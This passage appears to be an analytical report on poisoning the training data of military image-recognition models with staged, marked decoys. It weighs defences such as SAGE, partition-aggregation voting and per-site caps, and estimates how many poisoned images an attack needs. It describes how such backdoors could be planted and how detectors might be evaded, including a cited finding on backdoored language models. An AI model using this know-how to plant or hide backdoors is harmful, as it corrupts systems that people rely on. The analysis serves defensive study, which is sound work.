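The Spectral Signatures defense found 40% of the poisoned photographs, but when the researchers deleted the images it had identified and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. The attack probably still worked because roughly 80 of the 143 or so poisoned photographs would have remained, and about 75 had been enough for a successful attack.

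These defences rely on a trigger causing unusual activity inside the model. A real object used as a trigger looks like things the model already knows, so it activates many of the same neurons as a clean image. STRIP has a further problem because it blends two photographs, which makes everyday objects fade but leaves a bright digital pattern visible.

Activation Clustering could have helped the attacker, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. A defender who deleted everything it flagged would have raised the poisoned share from 25% to roughly a third.

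Newer tests are not much more encouraging. In *LaserGuider* (2024), which used another physical cue, Spectral Signatures detected 8% of the poisoned images and Activation Clustering detected 10%, while STRIP detected 37% of images with the cue. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) proposes what it describes as the first known method for detecting triggers that are real objects, but the method applies to faces, not vehicles.

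Defenders can also repair the model after training. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 ways of doing this in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones. All the attacks used edited images, not real objects.

### Cleaning data from a few confirmed examples

A defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned images can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this with a network that they train on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. For each unchecked image, SAGE estimates the probability of poisoning as

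ĝ = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ·sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

In one test, 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned with small pixel changes but kept their correct labels. The defence, SAGE, started with 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Against attacks on a single chosen test image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted no more than 2% of the training set. These attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

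SAGE was less effective against backdoors, cutting their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. On a dataset with 200 classes, it detected only half of the poisoned images, but the success rate of the one attack tested there still fell from 30% to 10%.

In the marked-decoy attack, the defender would have the most trouble confirming the first two examples. The photographs are unedited and correctly labeled, so an expert inspecting them one by one will find nothing wrong. Only the pattern across many photographs is suspicious. Even after somebody notices the pattern, SAGE might select every decoy, or every picture of one base, instead of every picture with the marking, because it compares whole images.

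Han and colleagues also warn that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisoned images less alike, which an adversary already does when it moves its decoys between backgrounds.

The images the defender has verified must also be free of poison. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a different detector perform worse than random choice. AutoDetect, which relies on a trusted sample of 99 images, might be similarly vulnerable, though TNO did not test this.

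### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified defences come with a proof that a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a particular answer, whatever those examples contain. They do this without trying to find the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each image's content. It trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on the answer. An added image enters only one group, so it can affect only one vote.

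Suppose 25 models examine a picture of a launcher, and 17 vote "launcher" while 8 vote "nothing there". Each model that the adversary turns takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap of nine shrinks by two. After four turned models the vote is 13 to 12 and the answer stands. The fifth makes it 12 to 13. The answer is therefore safe against any four added images. In general, if a tie goes to the original winner, the safe number is

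ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Replacing an image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

The table shows how many added or removed images the method could withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images.

| Data | Training images | Models | Certified number | Accuracy without poisoning |
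|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 56% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 56% |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 or 50 examples, so the defender can split the data among many models. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 left each with about 200 images, and both accuracy and the guarantee got worse. A single undefended model in Han and colleagues' tests was about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, though it used a different network. Splitting 720 training images of a rare launcher among 50 models would give each about 14, which is probably far too few.

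The guarantee is conservative because it assumes that one poisoned image is enough to corrupt a model. If each model instead needed 75 poisoned images to learn the backdoor, regardless of their share of the data, the adversary would need about 1,875 images to get 75 into each of 25 groups, because it cannot choose which group an image enters. If learning the backdoor depends on the poisoned share, splitting the data gives no such advantage, since each group has roughly the same poisoned share as the whole dataset.

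*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the voting guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the cue does not fool a model trained on clean data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting defences may need thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and potentially thousands of times as much data as one model. Better methods may not improve the guarantee much. Wang and colleagues point out that, if the lethal dose conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

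Newer certificates are tighter but cover fewer kinds of poisoning. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many wrong labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its prediction. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 models certified up to 26.5% more wrong labels than the older method with 1,000. But it covers only changed labels, so it doesn't apply to a staged scene, which adds images. The certificate in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) covers correctly labelled images, but only against small pixel changes, far smaller than those caused by putting a decoy in a field.

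For reconnaissance images, the protection also depends on what the rule assigns to a group. If it assigns single images, a thousand pictures of one decoy will reach every model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to any kind of object, as long as each object falls into one group and does not affect where the others go. A site would qualify if the rule used only its coordinates. The 17-to-8 vote would then be safe against four staged sites, however many pictures of each the rival took. Wang and Feizi apply the same idea to dates in their monthly models.

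Many decoy sites would still overwhelm the vote. A vote among k models can guarantee protection against at most k/2 decoy sites, so a guarantee against 250 would take at least 500 models.

### Limiting what one site can contribute

A cap on the number of images per site is simpler. If site i has nᵢ images and the cap is c, the number that remain is

Σ min(nᵢ, c)

The table applies a cap of five to 1,000 staged images.

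| How the 1,000 images are spread | Images left |
|---|---|
| 1 site | 5 |
| 10 sites, 100 each | 50 |
| 50 sites, 20 each | 250 |
| 250 sites, 4 each | 1,000 |

With a cap of five images per site, an adversary that needs 75 images in the training set must stage at least 15 sites, and one that needs 250 must stage at least 50. The rival loses little information by imposing the cap, because by the survey formula used earlier, with a correlation of 0.9, five images of one site are equivalent to 1.09 independent images and a thousand are equivalent to 1.11.

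But a cap can backfire in the same way as removing near-duplicates if the decoys move and the real launchers stay at a few bases. Suppose the rival has 3,000 pictures of real launchers at 12 bases and 1,000 of decoys at 250 sites. A cap of five pictures per site leaves 60 pictures of real launchers and all 1,000 of decoys, so the decoys' share rises from 25% to 94%.

Defining a site more broadly reduces the problem. If each of the 25 decoys moved within one district, and the rival counted each district as one site, only 125 decoy pictures would remain. A separate limit on decoy pictures could lower the count further, but every picture with the marking would still show a decoy, so the cue share would stay at 100%.

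Caps on the number of images per date mainly protect against bursts, such as hundreds of pictures of one parade. They do little against a slow campaign, since a thousand staged images spread over 300 days come to only three or four a day.

### Comparing sensors and testing on known equipment

A radar or infrared image of the same place can expose a decoy meant to pass as real. An inflatable launcher may reflect radar differently from a steel one, and it has no warm engine. Makers can add reflectors and heaters, but each addition raises the price. This check tends to catch all decoys of the same design or none, because a design that fails at one site will probably fail at the others. An adversary could not make up for a failed design by building more copies.

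Comparing sensors does not expose the marked-decoy attack in the same way, because the analysts already know that the decoys are fake, but it helps more after training. A painted marking may not show up on radar, and in that case a separate model trained on radar images would not learn the backdoor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poisoned camera model misses 90% of marked launchers and a radar model misses 40% of all launchers. If their mistakes are independent, both models miss 36% of marked launchers. The camera model would also keep overlooking objects that the radar model finds, which would warn the defender of a problem.

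Checking a radar model against a camera model requires radar and camera images taken at about the same time, before the launcher moves. The two models could also share a weakness. If decoys always stand in certain kinds of places, both models may learn to ignore those places, much as Scharf and colleagues' radar classifier learned from the background.

A defender can also add possible cues to the test images. The defender starts with images of launchers whose identity is certain for reasons other than their appearance, such as captured launchers or ones that a satellite photographed as they fired. The defender then uses software to add markings from the archive to these launchers and checks whether the detector still finds them. If the detector misses 2 of 20 launchers in the original images but 16 of the same 20 when a particular stripe is added, the stripe is suspect.

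Some evidence suggests that edited markings would be a fair test. When Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana edited in, the real objects set off the backdoor about as often as the edited ones. A military test might work less well because it would do the reverse, using edited markings to test a model trained on real ones.

The defender can use the archive to choose which markings to try, by counting how often each recurring marking appears on decoys and how often on real launchers. A marking that appears at 50 decoy sites and never on a real launcher has a cue share of 100%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as one factory painting all the decoys, but the model could learn the association either way. The defender could lower the cue share by collecting pictures of real launchers with the same marking, or by editing the marking onto some of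 the real launchers in the training set. The adversary could not restore it to 100% by staging more decoys.

### Genuine images that look wrong

Hershkovitz notes that aggressive filtering can also remove rare but valid examples, and these may be the images a military needs most. A new launcher, a vehicle under a net or a familiar tank in snow can look like an anomaly.

Suppose a filter deletes 2% of a training set but 20% of the genuine pictures of an unusual launcher, or 100 out of 500. If the adversary's decoys look more ordinary and only 2% of them are deleted, the decoys make up a larger share of the launcher-like images after filtering.

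Han and colleagues' comparisons show how much clean data and accuracy a defender can lose by filtering. A filter called EPIC deleted about 40% of CIFAR-10 in some tests and still found fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images. Another, FLARE, kept most backdoors below a 10% success rate, but the cleaned models were right only 46% to 55% of the time. SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when its verified clean reference images were two from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample.

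The alternative is to have people review what the software flags. Liezenga and colleagues prefer detection to automatic deletion partly because poisoned images can reveal what an opponent is attempting. In the AutoDetect example above, reviewing the 5,180 flagged images at one minute each would take about 86 hours, which a military could easily manage. The reviewers would find an odd patch quickly, but they could look at a correctly labelled decoy for much longer than a minute and still see no reason to remove it.

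## Estimating whether an adversary controls enough

Experiments suggest two rough rules for how much poison is enough: about 250 examples regardless of the dataset's size, or about 15% of the examples. A few hundred staged images could satisfy both rules for a weapon that only the adversary owns, but for a common vehicle they would satisfy the first and fall far short of the second. In either case, only images that reach the training set count, and with plausible losses at each step the adversary might have to stage 12,500 to get 250 into it.

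### Putting the steps together

An analyst who wants to know how exposed a model is can multiply the losses at each step. Let S be the number of pictures the rival takes of staged scenes, counting only those in which any marking is clear enough to see. The number of poisoned examples in the training set is then

K = S · f_selected · f_labelled · f_passed

The first fraction is the share of staged pictures that developers select for training. The second is the share of those that get the label the attack needs, and the third is the share of those that pass the checks. With C clean examples, the poisoning rate is

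rate = K / (K + C)

In the invented pipeline described earlier, 78 of 1,000 staged pictures reached the training set, and labellers gave 62 of them a useful label. If the developers' checks then removed two thirds of those 62, about 21 would remain, or 2% of the original 1,000.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the same quality helps an image at one step and hurts it at another. The marked-decoy attack has this problem because its decoys must fool the rival's search software but be recognised as fakes by its labellers. Suppose half of the decoys are crude and half are convincing. The search finds 20% of the crude ones and 80% of the convincing ones, while labellers recognise 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the convincing ones as fakes. On average, half of the decoys pass each step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%, but only 16% of each kind pass both. The formula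 therefore works only if each fraction is calculated from the images that survived the previous step.

### Three illustrative cases

The cases below involve an army truck that many countries use, a new launcher that only the adversary owns, and a model that a unit retrains on its own recent drone frames. The dataset sizes are invented.

| Case | Clean examples | Rate with 250 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for a 15% rate |
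|---|---|---|---|
| Common class | 100,000 | 0.25% | about 17,600 |
| Rare class | 400 | 38% | 71 |
| Local retraining | 5,000 | 5% | 882 |

The figure of 250 is the number of documents that planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested, and 15% is the low end of the range that Wenger and colleagues considered necessary for face recognition. The two rules call for the same amount of poison when

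C = 250 · (1 − 0.15) / 0.15 ≈ 1,400

With fewer clean examples than that, the 15% rule is easier for the adversary to meet. With more, it is harder.

If an attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum share, the larger figure applies, which is 17,600 for the truck, 250 for the launcher and 882 for the drone frames. If either is enough, the smaller figure applies, which is 250, 71 and 250 respectively. Requiring both instead of either raises the figure by a factor of 70 for the truck but only 3.5 for the other two.

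The count rule is better supported for backdoors whose cue rarely appears in clean images. The share rule better fits attacks that use no cue, such as filling the launcher class with decoys that pass as real, because every clean picture of a launcher counteracts the decoys' effect on the model.

The share rule also depends on what C includes. Wenger and colleagues measured 15% of the whole training set, not of one class. If the launcher's 400 pictures belong to a training set with 100,000 other images, 250 staged pictures are 38% of the launcher-like pictures but only 0.25% of the set. Applied to the whole set, the rule would require about 17,700 staged pictures, roughly 44 times as many as the rival has of the real launcher. The face experiments with added public figures suggest that requiring 15% of the whole set is too strict, but they do not establish that the share of one class is the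 right measure.

Nobody appears to have shown that either rule holds for staged scenes photographed from overhead. Liezenga and colleagues came closest, with tests on military vehicles. They edited the images and changed the labels, but still had to poison a substantial portion of the data for modest success. Both rules come from experiments in which the attacker chose the labels or wrote the model's answers. The adversary may need more poisoned images if the labels are correct, and no number may be enough if the model can recognise the decoys without the marking.

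With local retraining, an adversary can quickly supply a large share of the data, but getting many different scenes into a few weeks of footage is much harder. If the unit's software keeps one frame a second, 5,000 frames are about 83 minutes of video. A drone that circled one decoy for a quarter of an hour would supply 900 frames, enough for both rules. By the survey formula used earlier, with a correlation of 0.9 between frames, those 900 frames are equivalent to little more than one independent picture. If they were spread over 20 sites, with 45 frames from each, they would be equivalent to about 22.

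### What losses do to the estimate

If 2% of staged images survive every step, the adversary needs 50 times as many as it wants to end up with.

| Case | Staged images needed if 250 survivors are enough | Staged images needed if the rate has to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Common class | 12,500 | about 880,000 |
| Rare class | 12,500 | about 3,500 |
| Local retraining | 12,500 | about 44,000 |

In the earlier example, moving 25 decoys for ten months produced 1,000 pictures. At that pace, 3,500 pictures would take about three years, 12,500 would take more than ten, and 880,000 would take more than 700. With 310 decoys, the adversary could get the 12,500 in ten months. A large state could probably afford that, although the rival's analysts would learn a good deal from 310 decoys of a launcher the state had just introduced.

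These figures are averages. If each image survives or drops out independently, 12,500 staged images have only about a 51% chance of leaving 250 or more. For a 95% chance, the adversary has to stage about 13,800. That is only about 10% more, because random variation mostly averages out over thousands of independent images.

Images rarely drop out independently, though. An official may leave one base out of the dataset, which removes every picture of it. A deduplication tool may treat a month of pictures as one. If m images at a time share the same fate, and f is the overall share that survives, the standard deviation of the number of survivors is

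√(m · S · f · (1 − f))

With 12,500 images and a survival rate of 2%, an average of 250 images survive, however they are grouped. The standard deviation is about 16 when each image survives independently, 111 when images survive or are lost together in groups of 50, and 350 when the groups contain 500.

| Images accepted or rejected together | Chance that 12,500 staged images leave at least 250 | Chance that none survive | Staged images needed for a 95% chance of at least 250 |
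|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | practically zero | 13,800 |
| 50 | 56% | 0.6% | 22,800 |
| 500 | 40% | 60% | 74,500 |

With groups of 500, there is a 60% chance that no images get through and a 40% chance that at least 500 do, at least twice as many as the adversary wanted. An analyst who reports only the average of 250 would miss both possibilities.

Some of the rival's decisions affect every staged image at once. For example, a rule that tells labellers to box anything shaped like a launcher stops every marked decoy from serving the attack. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival's rules let 10% of staged images survive, and an 80% chance that they let none survive. The average survival rate is still 2%, but the adversary would end up with either about 1,250 poisoned examples or none, and staging more images could not raise its chance of success above 20%.

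### Which inputs change the verdict

Because K is a product of several factors, doubling any one of them doubles K. The factors with the widest plausible ranges therefore matter most.

| Input | Range in the earlier examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of overpasses on which the rival tasks its satellites | 3% to 30% | up to 6 times as many scenes photographed |
| Staged pictures that the search finds, out of 800 | 40 to 600 | 15 times as many examples |
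| Share of decoys with the label the attack needs | none to nearly all | decides whether the attack can work at all |
| Share that passes the checks | none, once an analyst searches for the marking, to all | decides whether the attack can work at all |
| Poisoned examples needed for a common class | 250 to 17,600 | 70 times |
| Poisoned examples needed for a rare class | 71 to 250 | 3.5 times |

For a common class, whether the adversary controls enough depends mainly on whether poisoning requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data. Experiments, not espionage, have to settle that question. For a rare class, both rules give requirements of the same order, so the rival's handling of decoys matters more. The adversary's budget matters much less than either, because tripling the number of decoys only triples K, while one labelling instruction can reduce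 K to zero.

A picture does not count towards S if the marking is too small to see in it, so the estimate can also fall to zero if the marking is too small in every picture. An analyst who knows the resolution of the imagery can determine whether the marking would be visible before estimating anything else.

The rival's analysts can make this estimate much better than the adversary can, because they can inspect the training set instead of guessing S or the fractions. For each recurring marking, they can count how many pictures show it, at how many sites, and with which labels. If the largest group of pictures that share a marking and come only from places one opponent controls has 12 pictures from two sites, this attack is an unlikely threat, however many scenes that opponent has staged. For the rare launcher with 250 staged pictures, checking all 650 pictures would take about 11 hours at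 one minute each. The count covers only features that analysts think to look for, so it could miss an unusual fence or a way of parking.

### How much control the published arguments assume

Most published arguments about military poisoning don't say how much data an adversary must control, and several assume access that makes the amount almost irrelevant. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2025, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for poisoning as a covert American operation. Conti describes poisoning as cheap and scalable but doesn't say how many poisoned examples it would take. He suggests that the most effective route may be a human source inside a foreign laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data. Compromising an engineer, in his view, would be the hardest and riskiest option but the most likely to succeed.

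In terms of the formula, an insider can bring all three fractions close to one. An insider who can write to the training set needs to insert only 250 files to get 250 poisoned examples, while an adversary with a survival rate of 2% has to stage 12,500 scenes. The insider can also set the labels, edit the images and check afterwards that the files are still there. The case for recruiting an insider is therefore much stronger than the case for staging scenes, and evidence that insiders can succeed does not show that staged scenes can. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly says that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations, and that an attacker who already has access to the computers often has more practical options.

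Conti also rejects the claim that corrupted data would "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make misidentification statistically more likely, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. Even raising a detector's miss rate from 10% to 12% would meet that standard, but such a change would be too small for a commander to plan around.

Conti expects part of the benefit to come from the opponent losing confidence in its own systems. Hershkovitz makes the same point from the defender's side, that the mere suspicion of poisoning may lead commanders to slow down, overrule their software or abandon it. A rival that discovers a marking on decoys might retrain its models and double-check their results for months, even if it had trained on no poisoned examples (K = 0). An adversary that wants to create doubt might therefore prefer the rival to find the scheme, whereas a backdoor has to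 stay hidden.

The INSS memorandum by Hershkovitz, dated April 2026, makes two statements about how much poisoned data an attack needs. Based on the language-model results, it states that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. It also states that efficient attacks often need less than 5% to 10% of the dataset, and sometimes far less. For the truck, 5% to 10% means about 5,300 to 11,100 poisoned examples, at least 21 times the count of 250. For the launcher, it means only 21 to 44, well below 250. Both statements summarise real experiments, but using one as a threshold would give an analyst a very different answer from using the other.

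Most of the memorandum's military examples involve more control than an adversary gets by staging a scene. In one, the attacker relabels enemy vehicles in drone images as civilian trucks. In another, satellite software learns to treat any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly. The symbol could be painted on real ships, but Hershkovitz presents the case as an example of specially crafted training images, which requires access to the files. The memorandum's best-known physical example, a sticker that made models misread a stop sign, comes from research on fooling models that were already trained. It shows that a small object can change a model's answer, but not that an attacker could train a model to respond to stickers just by placing them where cameras might photograph them.

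*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the clearest account of staging. It explains that data can be false even when uncompromised equipment collects them and secure systems store them, because an adversary can change what is in front of the sensor. It says the adversary must know how the data are collected, but does not estimate how much of the data the adversary would have to influence. The conditions in the formula show how demanding that requirement is, since an adversary may know that a rival photographs a base without knowing which photographs the rival will train on.

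### Poisoning compared with deception at the time of use

An adversary that can repaint its vehicles could skip poisoning and try to fool the finished model. Strom (2021) compared the two approaches in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college. The experiment used a simple classifier that draws a straight line between two simulated clusters of points on a plane. In 10,000 trials, Strom calculated how far an attacker had to move a target point to get it misclassified, and how far the attacker had to move one training point to get the same target misclassified where it was. On average, the training point had to move 165 times farther.

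That ratio says little about how many staged images an adversary would need, because the attacker could poison only one example. The reason is easiest to see if the classifier draws its line halfway between the averages of the two clusters. Moving one of n training points by a distance d moves its cluster's average by d/n, and the line by d/2n. To shift the line by a distance δ, the attacker must therefore move the point by

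d ≈ 2nδ

With 80 points in a cluster, the attacker must change the one poisoned point by about 160 times the shift it produces. If the attacker could move ten points, each would need to move only a tenth as far. This estimate leaves out other effects that a distant point has on the classifier, but it suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the size of the training set and on the attacker being limited to one poisoned example.

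Strom's attacker also knew a great deal, including the training data and the algorithm. An attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage, and an adversary staging scenes would know even less. The poisoned classifiers kept on average 77.5% of their original accuracy, a loss that ordinary testing would reveal. The thesis supports the limited conclusion that altering the input usually takes less effort than altering the training data when the attacker can do either. Strom recommends researching both, including in combination.

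Fooling a model that has already been trained is difficult in the field. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, tested this with a Jeep, a drone and printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors. The attackers had complete knowledge of the three detectors. When the researchers added the patterns to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed versions sometimes interfered with detection, but they stopped working when the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers concluded that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic distances.

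Zhang and colleagues assumed no control over the training data, so their report has no estimate of K. It is relevant to poisoning because a backdoor's cue must be visible both in the training pictures and in wartime, and the adversary controls neither the angle nor the scale in either case. But the patterns in the Jeep test depended on fine detail, while a backdoor can use a plain stripe or a large object, so the result is stronger evidence against calculated patterns than against simple markings.

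The RAND researchers also calculated that a pattern that hid a vehicle in 99% of frames would still let a detector identify it once every 3.3 seconds of video, which is enough for software to track it. They assumed 30 frames a second and unrelated errors in different frames. Poisoning might work better for the adversary, because a detector that has learned to ignore a marking would tend to miss the vehicle in every frame that shows the marking clearly. But it would detect the vehicle whenever mud, shadow or a turn hid the marking.

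In a short note, Zhang and colleagues add that decoys could give the defender a set of examples to train against. Staging more marked decoys therefore makes the rival's model more likely to learn the marking, but also more likely to learn to recognise decoys without it. Training against a deception can work well. In the RAND radar test, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's precision score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with the reflectors brought it back to 56%.

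### The adversary cannot see whether it worked

Attackers normally improve by trial and error. The Belfer Center report describes how someone trying to get past an online content filter can keep uploading altered files until one stays up. But an adversary that stages scenes for a foreign military makes a single attempt that lasts for years, and that military has no reason to publish whether it worked.

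This affects how many images the adversary must stage as well as its chance of success. If it believes that between 0.2% and 20% of its images survive, it needs to stage anywhere from 1,250 to 125,000 to end up with 250 poisoned examples. Without feedback, it can't know when it has staged enough, so it must either risk stopping too early or run a programme that may be up to a hundred times larger than necessary, with a greater risk of discovery each year.

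The adversary could train a stand-in model on its own pictures and see whether that model learns the marking. In the RAND experiments on small photographs, attacks calculated on a stand-in lowered the real model's accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for attacks calculated on the real model. But those attacks altered finished images digitally, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stand-in may have done well because the collection of photographs was so uniform. For poisoning, a stand-in can show that a marking is learnable from 250 pictures, but not whether the rival's training set contains 250 such pictures or none, which is the larger uncertainty.

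The adversary could test the poisoning on the rival by parking a marked launcher in the open in peacetime, but this would add a contrary example to the rival's archive. The adversary would also learn little, because it would probably see no reaction whether or not the model detected the launcher.

Even in war, as noted earlier, a launcher's survival would be weak evidence. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 10% chance that the backdoor works. A marked launcher has a 90% chance of surviving its first day if it does, and a 70% chance if it does not. If the launcher survives, the chance that the backdoor works rises only to

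(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%

Ten survivors out of ten would raise it to about 58%, if their fates were independent.

The uncertainty limits what an army could do with a backdoor that did exist. Imagine that a launcher hidden under nets has an 80% chance of surviving, while one in the open has a 90% chance if the rival's model ignores it and a 30% chance if not. With these invented figures, leaving it in the open makes sense only if the adversary is more than

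(0.8 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 83%

sure that the backdoor works. An adversary that cannot tell whether the rival's training set contains 1,250 of its images or none has no basis for such confidence. It could still put the marking on launchers and keep them under nets, but the nets would then often cover the marking.

Hershkovitz notes that a dormant backdoor can also leave the defender unsure whether a model or dataset is clean. But the defender can reduce its uncertainty by inspecting its own data and testing its own model, whereas the adversary has to commit its vehicles to find out.
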